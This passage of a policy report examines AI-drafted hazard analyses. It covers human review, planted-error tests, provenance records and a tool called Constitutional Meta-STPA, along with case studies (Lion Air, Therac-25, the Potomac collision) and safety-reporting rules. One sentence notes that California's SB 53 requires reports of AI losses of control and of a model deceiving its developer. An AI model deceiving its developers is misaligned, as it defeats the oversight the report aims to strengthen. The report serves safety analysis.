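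The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA and NHTSA, has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes both and argues that good policy and legal doctrine require people to check any AI output used in making rules. Agencies also have to publish proposed rules and respond to significant public comments, so outsiders can point out what is missing, but most hazard analyses never get that kind of outside scrutiny.

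Ascher worries that human reviewers could approve AI text without properly checking it. Ascher proposes that agencies produce only as much AI text as their staff can properly evaluate, show reviewers the prompts behind it, and not use AI where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court case, but would have much more trouble checking that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent.

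Under this test, AI could help write individual entries in a hazard analysis, since an engineer can check, for example, whether a blocked tube would have the effects listed. The claim that a list is complete fails the test, because engineers can check it only by searching for hazards again. AI could therefore suggest hazards, but its list should not replace the engineers' own search.

The military also had general principles requiring its AI systems to be traceable and people to use appropriate judgement. But according to Schuler, organisations follow different safety procedures and share no single standard for verifying what an AI produces. CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred before the one about the ship.

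### Writing the human analysis first

As a safeguard, engineers could finish their own hazard analysis before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. This does not remove the problem, since the tumour experts also made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct judgements. The team could also keep the engineers' original list of hazards and require a written reason for deleting anything from it.

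Siddique modelled what share of all hazards a team would find under different arrangements. The model assumes that a person working alone finds 85 percent and an AI working alone finds 65 percent. If the AI drafts first and one person reviews the draft with 40 percent less time, they find 68 percent, because the reviewer catches only about 9 percent of the hazards the AI missed. If the person works first and the AI then looks for gaps, they find 90 percent.

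Siddique acknowledges that these figures are illustrative. The comparison is also uneven because only the reviewer of the AI draft loses time. The same formulas give different results when everyone has the same amount of time.

| Arrangement | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, one person reviews | 70% | 68% |
| One person drafts, AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

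With full time, working first gives the person a large advantage. With 40 percent less time, the order makes almost no difference, though both arrangements still do much better than a person working alone. The model assumes that a person's ability falls in proportion to the time available, which may be too pessimistic. Still, if a company tells its engineers to write their own analysis first but cuts their schedule because they have AI, it could lose most of the benefit of having them work first.

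Siddique also considers three people and an AI who work separately and then combine their lists, which together catch 88 percent. Three people without the AI would also find about 88 percent, so the AI adds almost nothing in this formula. Nearly all the remaining misses come from blind spots that Siddique assumes everyone shares. To reduce these misses, a team would need someone with different experience, such as an intensive care nurse for the pump.

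### Planted errors

A company can measure how well its reviewers work by planting errors in a document and counting how many they find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers this way, using 145 errors planted in research manuscripts. One kind of error made a manuscript's abstract contradict its results. For example, an abstract reported a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results gave the correct figure of 2.25.

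In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of information taken from published sources and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages of text. It did not notice that the researchers had swapped two columns and several rows, which put wrong information in 40 cells. It cited page numbers as evidence that some of the wrong information was correct. Newer models may do better, but a company can find out only by testing the model it plans to use.

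Most of these errors were wrong or contradictory entries, but a test of hazard reviewers also has to include omissions. For example, testers could remove ten hazards from an old, well-studied analysis, along with the requirements that refer to them, and see how many the reviewers restore. This would directly estimate the 20 or 70 percent in the earlier example.

Ten omissions would be too few for a firm conclusion, because a reviewer who restored eight could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The test is also easier than real work in one respect, because somebody had already thought of every hazard the testers removed. A good result is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a poor one is a clear warning. The testers should use a copy of the document so that a planted omission cannot end up in a real design.

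### Provenance records

A provenance record lists the person, tool, model version and input that produced each part of an analysis. With such a record for the report on the Chinese ship, commanders could have known from the start that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. Officials discovered this only after the operation had begun.

Siddique suggests that assessors ask whether a person or a model worked first on each part of the analysis, what evidence there is that the model was good enough for that task, and how many of the entries came from the model with only light editing. An accurate record would let assessors answer the first and last questions. If an omission were found in one project, the record would also help the company find its other projects that used the same model and prompt.

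A record of AI use does not reveal what the AI omitted. The record can also be wrong, because an engineer who copies a paragraph from a chatbot may not write that down. It also has to be kept until someone needs it. On the Cambrian lines, engineers erased evidence while restoring service.

### A tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* introduced Constitutional Meta-STPA, a program that combines several safeguards, in July 2026. Its developers at Iowa State University first applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools in general. They asked what could go wrong if, for example, nobody logged a request to the model or somebody sent out a report with unresolved errors. From the answers, they derived eight rules for running such a tool. They also wrote 21 principles for the analysis itself, such as not inventing standards and stating what the analysis leaves out. Together, the rules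 and principles form the tool's "constitution", which it includes in its instructions to the model.

The model proposes losses, hazards and a set of controllers with their actions. The program then creates four blank entries for each action, one for each way an action can be unsafe under STPA. The model has to describe a danger in each entry or explain why there is none, so it can't silently skip one. Automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording and unverified standards. If they find errors, the program will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them.

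To test the 21 principles, the developers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as invented citations or overconfident conclusions. They scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 without the principles to 1.85 with them, and the share of responses with full marks rose from 10 to 80 percent. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. So specific instructions helped the model avoid these faults, but the score did not measure how many real hazards it missed.

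The developers also had models analyse a description of the tool and searched the results for keywords matching the principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 principles and all eight rules. GPT-4o and its smaller version covered 12 principles and three rules. The developers concluded that the model's ability was the limiting factor.

Their other results weaken this conclusion. The two GPT-4o models covered all eight rules when the developers gave them a 490-word description instead of the 227-word one, with more detail but no new components. The keyword score therefore depends partly on how much text the models receive and write.

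An earlier trial had suggested that models covered all eight rules only when they had the full constitution. The developers repeated it with settings meant to reduce random variation and did not get the same result. The GPT-4o models covered six of the eight rules with no constitution and three with the full one, though further repeats showed that much of this difference was noise. The developers reported the failed replication, which shows that a single impressive run is weak evidence that a safety tool works.

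The number of unsafe control actions the tool listed also depended greatly on the choice of model. In tests on emergency braking, a drone's automatic landing and an infusion pump, one model averaged 45 per system and another averaged 183. A longer list is not necessarily better, but an engineer who saw only the shorter one would not know how much another model might have added.

For each run, the tool stores the model, its settings and a digital fingerprint of the system description and constitution. It also logs every request to the model, but by default it keeps only fingerprints of the text. Investigators could use these to verify that a saved prompt is the original, but not to reconstruct a lost one. A company that might need to investigate an accident years later would have to turn on the option to store the full text.

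In one test, another gap formed when a model returned incomplete answers for eight entries and the program recorded them as "not applicable". The log records what happened, but a reviewer who reads only the finished table could think these entries had been judged to pose no danger, unless the table clearly marks them as incomplete.

Blank entries alone would not have saved the imaginary pump, because its designers asked the right question with the wrong patient in mind. A model could make the same mistake and still pass every automatic check. The tool's developers consider the most important missing test to be having practising safety engineers score its analyses.

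## What warnings did incident reports give before past accidents?

If reviewers miss an error in a hazard analysis, the next chance to find it comes when the system is in use and something goes wrong without causing serious harm. Such an event is called a precursor if it shares a cause with a possible accident. A precursor can improve the hazard analysis only if somebody describes it well enough, the description reaches people who know what the analysis assumed, and those people act on it. Before several well-known accidents, somebody had recorded a precursor or an earlier injury, but the information stopped at different points in this process.

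### Lion Air: what the captain left out

On the evening of October 28, 2018, the 737 MAX that crashed the next morning flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a different crew. The stick shaker was active for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the captain used the cutout switches, and the crew trimmed by hand after that.

After parking in Jakarta, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed readings disagreed, the altitude readings disagreed, and a light had warned of a pressure difference in the system that gives the control column its feel. According to KNKT, the captain left out the stick shaker, the automatic trim, the cutout switches and the manual trimming. The captain believed the airspeed disagreement had set off the stick shaker, so it did not seem to be a separate fault.

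Each of the three logged problems had its own message or light in the cockpit, but MCAS had neither. Boeing's decision to keep MCAS out of the manuals made the precursor harder to report, because the captain could not have named the system. The crew had also returned the cutout switches to their normal position after landing, which removed a clue that an engineer might have noticed.

Working from the log, the engineer in Jakarta flushed the lines that carry outside air pressure to the instruments, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the airplane passed, and released it at 2:30 in the morning. The procedures for the reported airspeed and altitude alerts did not include a check of the angle-of-attack values. A separate alert, "AOA Disagree", would have led the engineer to that check, but it did not work on this airplane because a software error had tied it to an optional display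 that Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing knew about the error but had judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in the next update of the display software.

The captain did mention the trim in an electronic report to the airline's safety department, writing that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". MCAS was an extension of that system, so this was probably the best written clue. But the department did not process reports outside office hours, and it acknowledged this one at about 8:30 a.m., two hours after the crash. The captain also sent the text of the report to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and took it for an everyday technical problem.

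A complete log entry might well have kept the airplane on the ground. It could also have prepared the next crew, whose cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous flight's problems. KNKT considers the previous flight a serious incident, which Lion Air was required to report to investigators.

Even with a perfect report, Boeing could hardly have corrected its hazard analysis in the seven and a half hours between the two flights. The evidence against the analysis was the flight recorder data showing how long the crew had taken to identify the problem. Someone who knew Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses would have had to see that data.

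### Therac-25: complaints that only the maker could compare

Hospitals using the Therac-25 correctly reported that the machine might have burned a patient. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the hospitals' complaints and the manufacturer AECL's replies.

| Date and place | What the hospital reported or asked | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Could the machine deliver an electron beam without spreading it? | This was not possible |
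| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | A patient had received an overdose | Blamed a switch, changed it, and told users that safety had greatly improved |
| January 1986, Yakima, Washington | A patient had unexplained burns | The machine could not have caused them, and there had apparently been no similar injuries |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | A patient had received an overdose | An overdose was impossible, and the hospital might have an electrical problem |
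| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | A second patient had received an overdose, and the physicist could reproduce the fault | Confirmed the fault, reported it to the US Food and Drug Administration and wrote to users |

AECL's reply to Yakima wrongly denied that there had been other injuries. AECL itself had investigated the Hamilton overdose seven months earlier, and the patient in Marietta had already sued. The letter's writer may not have known this, but somebody at AECL did. The hospital had no independent way to check, and users did not hold their first group meeting until August 1986, after five of the six overdoses.

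AECL had reason to believe its replies because its fault tree made a computer error seem less likely than almost any other explanation for a burn. AECL's answer to Yakima included two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have been responsible. When an analysis leaves out a cause, a manufacturer can use the analysis to dismiss the reports that would reveal that cause. Comparing the complaints would have made them harder to dismiss, since an electrical problem in one Texas hospital could not explain injuries in Georgia, Ontario and Washington.

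The physicist in Tyler and the operator who had treated both patients finally worked out which keystrokes caused the fault and how fast the operator had to type them. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until the physicist explained that speed mattered. AECL then sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to tape over the switch underneath. The Food and Drug Administration objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, so a hospital had little reason to treat it as urgent.

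In November 1985, after the Hamilton overdose but before anyone had found the software fault, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks. The bureau could see that the software needed more hardware protection without knowing which line of code was wrong. AECL had still not fitted an independent check of the turntable's position in January 1987, when the beam came on in Yakima with the mirror in its path. Such a check would probably have prevented that overdose.

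### Washington: thousands of close encounters

The midair collision over Washington, D.C., is the best-documented recent case of warnings spread across many databases, although automation was not central to the accident. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The underlying mistake was in the design of a helicopter route. A helicopter following the east bank of the Potomac at 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Farther from the bank, the gap was even smaller.

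Investigators found several sets of records that pointed to the danger.

| Record | Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 in less than five years, about 18 a year | Airlines, unions and the FAA reviewed reports but did not identify the risk |
| Cockpit warnings that tell a crew to climb or descend | About 15 a month | A data-sharing programme could get the readings from ground receivers but did not actively monitor them |
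| The FAA's automated risk system | About 390 a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA did not identify the collision risk from them |
| Radar tracks | 5.6 a month within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | The FAA had not used them to count such encounters |

The rate of 390 a month corresponds to the 15,214 events between October 2021 and December 2024 that FlightGlobal and other outlets reported. Flying magazine adds that 85 of these events were extremely close. The number of pilot reports also happens to be 85, but the two counts come from different data.

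The total of 15,214 does not measure how many collisions nearly happened, because many of the pilots may have seen each other and passed safely, as the rules allowed. It is hard to interpret without also knowing how many helicopters flew too high. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that 49 percent of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once. Because the margin was only 75 feet, that finding alone should have led somebody to question the route.

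No one outside the FAA could easily have put these numbers together. The Army had no flight-monitoring programme for its helicopters and took no part in the data-sharing programme. Its battalion in Washington had no hazard reports on file about the routes. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's radar data or automated risk system. Encounters close to the runway were also less likely to leave a record, because collision-avoidance equipment, to avoid false alarms, does not tell crews to climb or descend when they are below 900 feet.

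The FAA had access to most of the data, but according to Gizmodo its staff reviewed near-collisions case by case. In 2022 the agency introduced a process for analysing encounters together, then withdrew it for revision after three months. It also had no standard definition of a close encounter, and Price notes that early and later estimates of how many had occurred conflicted. A reviewer who looks at encounters one at a time can take each safe ending as evidence that pilots are coping.

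Controllers at the airport had understood the danger without these statistics. After a near miss in 2013, they formed a helicopter working group that proposed ways to make the route safer, but the FAA did not adopt the proposals. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB faults the FAA both for analysing too little data and for not acting on local recommendations. A better database would have addressed only the first failure, though it might have given the controllers a stronger case.

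The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its list of causes with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path. The list also includes the FAA's failure to review the routes regularly and mistakes by the helicopter crew and the control tower. The last contributing factor is the lack of effective data sharing. The board asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them and notify everyone involved while the data still exist. It also asked the FAA to add a missing requirement, design criteria that guarantee vertical separation between helicopter routes and approach paths.

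### Between the two 737 MAX crashes

The FAA easily drew attention to MCAS after Lion Air flight 610 crashed. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the crash, it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a false angle-of-attack reading. By December 3, it had estimated what would happen if Boeing never corrected the software.

The estimate was more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the new instructions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the fleet's life as 30 years, or about one crash every two years. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* gives it as 45 years. Both use an eventual fleet of 4,800 airplanes. The MAX kept flying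 after an FAA review board in Seattle discussed the estimate on December 11.

This decision is easier to understand if one considers only the risk before the expected fix. Spread evenly over 4,800 airplanes and 30 years, 15 crashes is one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single airplane. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If about 400 airplanes flew until then, they would accumulate about 230 airplane-years, and the chance of another crash before the fix would be roughly 2 percent. Boeing was aiming for April 12, according to Insurance Journal (2020), which would have made the chance even smaller.

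But the calculation depended on how pilots would respond. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds. If the true figure was 90 out of 100, the chance of another crash by July rises from 2 percent to about 20 percent. By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced MCAS with a false reading, and one of them had crashed. Neither crew had received the new instructions, so their record did not disprove the FAA's assumption, but it gave little support for a success rate as high as 99 percent.

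The source of the 1 in 100 figure is unclear. The Columbian describes a different analysis in which an FAA engineer asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would fail to respond properly, got hugely varying answers, and chose 1 in 100 as a reasonable average. The engineer said the method takes something qualitative and "makes it look quantitative". AECL's fault tree had the same weakness.

In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that the company told the FAA or the airlines. One slow response does not establish how often crews fail. However, this one came from a professional test pilot and exceeded the limit that the FAA later assumed almost every crew would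 meet.

The first crash also led investigators and engineers back to the faulty analysis well before the second. On December 17, 2018, seven weeks after the first crash, Boeing gave the FAA an account of how it had developed MCAS. Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had "identified and not analyzed" a false reading from one sensor. It also acknowledged that they had finished their failure analysis before the design change and had not repeated it, and that the hazard table still contained the old limit on MCAS. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules, and the FAA agreed in early 2019.

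That conclusion may have been correct about Boeing's compliance, but it did not show that the airplane was safe to fly in the meantime. The interim protection was a set of instructions for pilots, so it relied on the same kind of prompt response that the original hazard rating had assumed and the first crash had put in doubt. In an interview with committee staff, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended this reliance on pilots on the grounds that they are part of the system.

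The FAA also failed to share information internally. Bahrami did not know the details of the crash estimate, and the committee could not establish which senior officials had seen it. In February 2019, Bahrami and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". FAA administrator Stephen Dickson later testified that the agency had not known the root cause when it made the estimate, but he confirmed in written answers that it knew after the first crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. By early 2019, the FAA had identified the hazard, estimated the deaths and started work on a remedy, but had not grounded the aircraft.

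### A correction before anyone was hurt

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, handled a warning incident more successfully. On December 11, 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was injured.

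Waymo found that its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the truck was facing one way and travelling another. It began installing a correction nine days after the collisions, finished in January, and filed a recall of the old software on 444 vehicles with NHTSA in February 2024. In effect, Waymo replaced an assumption about vehicle movement that almost always holds but fails for a badly towed truck.

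Several circumstances made this easier than in the other cases. The collisions left physical damage, so nobody had to decide whether they were worth reporting. Two cars made the same mistake within minutes, which made a random fault unlikely. Waymo wrote the software, operated the whole fleet and had the recordings from both cars, so the report did not have to pass from a hospital or an airline to a distant manufacturer. Waymo could also install the correction itself, without waiting for customers to do it.

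On the Cambrian Coast line, a train driver's report of a faulty screen also exposed an error before anyone was hurt. Correcting it involved more people, though, and investigators needed access to the software and its safety documents to connect the report to the server's design.

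## Which reporting rules could expose an analytic error, including one made by AI?

Most safety reporting rules apply only after equipment fails or somebody gets hurt. US nuclear power is an exception. A reactor owner who discovers a serious omission in a safety analysis has to report it, even if the plant has run without trouble for years. These rules apply no matter who made the mistake, so they already cover errors in an AI-generated analysis.

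### Errors that nuclear plants have to report

The central rule is section 50.73 of the federal nuclear regulations, which eCFR's *Licensee event report system* gives in full. A plant's owner must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a written report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. One such event is an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded plant safety", meaning that the plant was in a dangerous state its safety analyses did not cover. Another is anything that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, such as shutting down the reactor or removing heat. The discovery of an inadequate design or analysis can fall into this second category.

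Morris explained in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC Request to Revise NUREG-1022* (2015), a letter written for the NRC, that a condition must be reported if it "could have prevented" the safety system from working, even if the system has not failed. Under a similar rule, the maker of the imaginary infusion pump would have had to report its mistake when it realised that a stopped pump could kill, even before any patient had died.

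The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, published in 2024, gives examples of unanalyzed conditions. In one, gas in an instrument line could cause a gauge to give operators a misleading reading. In another, a system that should survive any single failure turns out not to. Owners don't have to report minor variations or most problems with a single piece of equipment.

The same guidance has a weak point in its definition of "discovery". If the owner can't readily tell whether a condition is serious enough to report, the 60 days begin only when an evaluation confirms that it is. The NRC reasonably wanted fewer reports that owners later withdraw. The guidance asks owners to match the evaluation to the possible danger, but it sets no limit on how long the evaluation may take.

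Reports can also lead other plants to find the same error. On December 16, 2013, the Farley plant in Alabama reported that the wires connecting its batteries to meters in the control room had no fuses. A fire could short-circuit a wire and overheat it, starting a second fire that might damage the equipment needed to shut down the reactors. Farley's fire analysis had not included this risk. Nothing had burned, and both reactors were running at full power. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 17, 2013* (2013), Farley's engineers checked the wiring because of reports about similar circuits elsewhere in the industry.

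Part 21 of the nuclear regulations applies to suppliers as well as plant owners. It counts safety-related design and analysis services as components, so a faulty analysis can be a defect just as a faulty valve can. A company that finds a possible defect has 60 days to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard, and must send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. Once a responsible officer learns of a reportable defect, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing.

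Section 50.46 covers the computer models that predict how hot the fuel would get if a reactor lost its cooling water. An owner must estimate how much any error in such a model changes the predicted peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, and report it at least once a year. If the change exceeds 50 degrees Fahrenheit, the owner must report it within 30 days. When there are several errors, the owner adds up their sizes regardless of direction. If one error made the prediction 30 degrees too high and another made it 30 degrees too low, the total would be 60 degrees, and the owner would have to report within 30 days even though the errors cancelled out.

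This rule leaves little room for argument because it defines a significant error by a number. But it works only for errors that can be expressed as a temperature. It does not cover a hazard that nobody listed, because no temperature was calculated for it.

### An earthquake missing from the guidance

A Part 21 report by the supplier GE Hitachi shows how the process handles an omission. In a boiling water reactor, control blades slide between metal boxes of fuel to stop the nuclear reaction. The boxes can distort and rub against the blades. In December 2008, GE Hitachi gave plants guidance on how much friction was acceptable.

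In July 2010 GE Hitachi found that the engineering evaluations behind this guidance had left out earthquakes. An earthquake could press the boxes and blades together when the operators needed to stop the reactor. In early September the company sent the NRC an interim report listing plants with a total of 35 reactors, the same number of boiling water reactors that Morris counted in the whole country a few years later.

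The evaluation took much longer than 60 days. In December 2010 GE Hitachi expected to finish by August 2011, but that month it asked for more time. On September 26, 2011, it concluded that the defect was reportable. Blades with friction within the limits of the 2008 guidance might not go in fully if a severe earthquake struck while a reactor was at low pressure. GE Hitachi recommended stricter limits and extra tests for the older reactor designs, and ruled out the problem for the newest design. It updated the guidance again in 2012 and 2013.

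The owners and the NRC therefore learned about a missing hazard before an earthquake revealed it. The messages identified the faulty document, what it had left out, the affected plants and the correction. The interim report was valuable because 14 months passed between the discovery and the conclusion, and it warned people in the meantime. The rule required GE Hitachi to tell others about the error, but somebody at the company had to find it first.

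The published messages include no explanation of why the engineers had left out earthquakes. If an AI model had drafted the evaluations, the company could have satisfied the NRC with the same messages, without mentioning the model, and nobody outside the company could have looked for other documents the model had drafted. Similarly, the rule for plant owners requires them to report the manufacturer and model number of every component that failed, but not the name of any tool used to produce a faulty analysis. But the NRC can demand extra information about an unusually complex or significant event, so it could already ask whether AI was involved.

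### The 2026 overhaul

These duties may soon change. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its rules under Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to modernise them. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists aims that include clarifying and updating the reporting of defects, updating the reporting of nonemergency events, and reducing routine reporting and recordkeeping. The NRC planned to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). A separate proposal from July 2026 would also amend Part 50, which contains the cooling-model rule, and its final version is planned for February.

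On that timetable, the existing duties still applied in December 2026. The NRC can rewrite the details of defect reporting but can't abolish the duty to report by itself, because Congress created it in section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Reduced recordkeeping could still keep investigators from finding out how an analysis was produced.

The plan to change nonemergency reporting is older. Besides filing the 60-day report, owners must notify the NRC of some events within one, four or eight hours (Nuclear News, *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements*, 2021). In 2018, an industry group petitioned the agency to drop these quick notifications for nonemergency events. In comments summarised in the Federal Register (2021), several companies listed the written reports, but not the quick notifications, among their main sources of information about problems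 at other plants.

This suggests that analytic errors would still become known without the quick notifications, as long as written reports are still required. But Farley's notice about the unfused wires counts somewhat against the industry's argument, because it cites two of these notifications by number. Written reports would have contained the same warning, but perhaps up to two months later.

The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order, in October 2026, concerns licensing. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that applicants may now support commercial designs with analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors, though the NRC will still evaluate the commercial projects independently. Reusing evidence saves work, but as with Ariane 5, somebody has to check whether the old assumptions hold for the new design.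 More reuse also makes it more important to report errors in the original analysis to everyone who relied on it.

### Rules for aircraft, cars and AI

Reporting rules in other fields mostly start with an event. The table compares five of them.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Can it record AI use in the design analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA defect rule (14 CFR 21.3) | A failure or defect that causes, or in some cases could cause, a listed event such as interference with normal control | 24 hours after the company determines this | FAA | Only in the free description |
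| NHTSA crash order for automated vehicles | A crash with the system on at impact or shortly before | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for many others | NHTSA | Only in the free description; the form asks for the car's own software version |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or another serious harm that a high-risk AI system causes directly or indirectly | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Yes, if the drafting tool is the AI system being reported; otherwise only in the description |
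| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier AI model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Only if the incident itself qualifies |
| OECD common framework | An AI incident, or an event that could plausibly have led to one | None; voluntary | Whoever adopts the framework | Yes, in the description of the AI system and its task |

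The FAA's rule comes closest to the nuclear ones because it covers some defects before they cause trouble. But that part of the rule covers products that have left a manufacturer's quality system, so it suits a badly made part better than a hazard rated too low. The law Congress passed in 2020 after the 737 MAX crashes goes further for airliners. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. They must also disclose newly discovered information, or a change in design or analysis, that would materially alter what they submitted. If the law had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had a clearer duty to tell the FAA that MCAS could now move the stabilizer four times as far.

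The version of the order on automated vehicles that took effect in June 2025 does not require reports of events that end without a crash. Uber's safety drivers may have exposed the gap in the software's rules many times when they braked for jaywalkers, but the order would not require a report of those events. A company could still have to report a defect under NHTSA's recall rules once it decided that one existed.

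Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements it depends on to as late as December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. Even in full force, Article 73 may not expose an error in a hazard analysis, because a chatbot that helps an engineer write the analysis is not necessarily a high-risk system, and the product that later hurts somebody may contain no AI.

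Article 55 of the Act could fill this gap. Since August 2025, it has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include incidents that a model causes indirectly, so a death that resulted from a model's faulty analysis could count. But the provider would first have to learn that its model was involved, and without a provenance record the manufacturer might not know either.

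California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report thefts of model weights and losses of control that result in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from specific causes such as help with weapons or a cyberattack. If a model omitted a hazard from the analysis of a medical pump, the developer would almost certainly not have to report it under this law, even if a patient died.

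The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its common reporting framework in February 2025. Its reporting criteria are broad enough to include precursors to accidents, and companies could use its questions about the AI system's task to report that a model drafted a safety analysis. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require a manufacturer to report an embarrassing mistake.

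The imaginary pump would also come under US medical device rules. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise work as intended. If the pump stopped and a nurse restarted it in time, the manufacturer could argue that it had worked as specified and so had not malfunctioned. The better argument is that a pump sold for intensive care is not working as intended if it endangers a patient, but the event would be reported only if someone at the company made that argument.

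### A minimal report

An analytic error will be easier to find if a report identifies the assumption that turned out to be wrong. Reporting rules should require a report whenever an event or discovery contradicts a safety-relevant assumption in an approved analysis, even if no one was hurt. Four items could be added to existing forms without creating a new reporting system.

Suppose an AI model drafted the pump's hazard analysis and a nurse restarted the stopped pump just in time. The manufacturer's report might contain these entries.

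| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption contradicted | A patient can safely wait for a nurse to restart a stopped pump |
| Document that holds it | Hazard analysis, version 3, "delivery stops", rated minor |
| Provenance record | The model and version that drafted the entry, the product description it received, and the engineer who approved it |
| Other systems that used the same tool | Two other pumps and a ventilator |

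Neither the nurse nor the hospital could supply any of this. They should report what happened, how long the pump was stopped and the patient's condition. The manufacturer should then add the four items, because it has the documents. If hospitals had to identify the faulty assumption themselves, they would probably report less.

Some errors are omissions, so nobody can cite a line that contains them. Uber's software, for example, had no rule for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The form should therefore accept "no document covers this" as an answer to the second item. That answer would be especially useful because a regulator could learn from it that a hazard may be missing from the analysis altogether.

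The provenance record should cover work by people too. If the form covered only AI, a company could avoid the item by not recording its use of a chatbot, and investigators would not find out when two human teams had copied the same old analysis. "Unknown" should also be an acceptable answer, since an engineer under pressure to complete the form might otherwise guess.

The last item gives the company a list of other products to check, but does not show that they are defective. The same model may have received a better description of the ventilator and produced a sound analysis. Each manufacturer knows only about its own products, so the regulator would have to compare reports from different companies.

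The nuclear rule for suppliers is a good starting point for the deadline. The manufacturer would report the event promptly and, within 60 days, send the four items or, if it had not finished, an interim report. The 60 days should begin when the company learns of the event, not when it agrees that its analysis was wrong. GE Hitachi's interim reports identified the missing earthquake, the document and the affected plants long before the company finished its calculations.

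### How much could tracing improve the odds?

A report can expose an analytic error only if someone connects it to the analysis. Suppose an error causes 30 precursors for every accident, people report 20 percent of the precursors, and investigators trace 10 percent of those reports to the analysis. Investigators would then trace an average of 0.6 precursors to the analysis for each accident (30 × 0.2 × 0.1).

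With 0.6 recognised precursors per accident, the chance that a recognised precursor comes before the first accident is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 percent. If investigators trace half of the reports instead, they recognise three precursors per accident, and the chance doubles to 3/4, or 75 percent.

| Precursors reported | Reports traced to the analysis | Recognised precursors per accident | Chance of recognising one before the first accident |
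|---|---|---|---|
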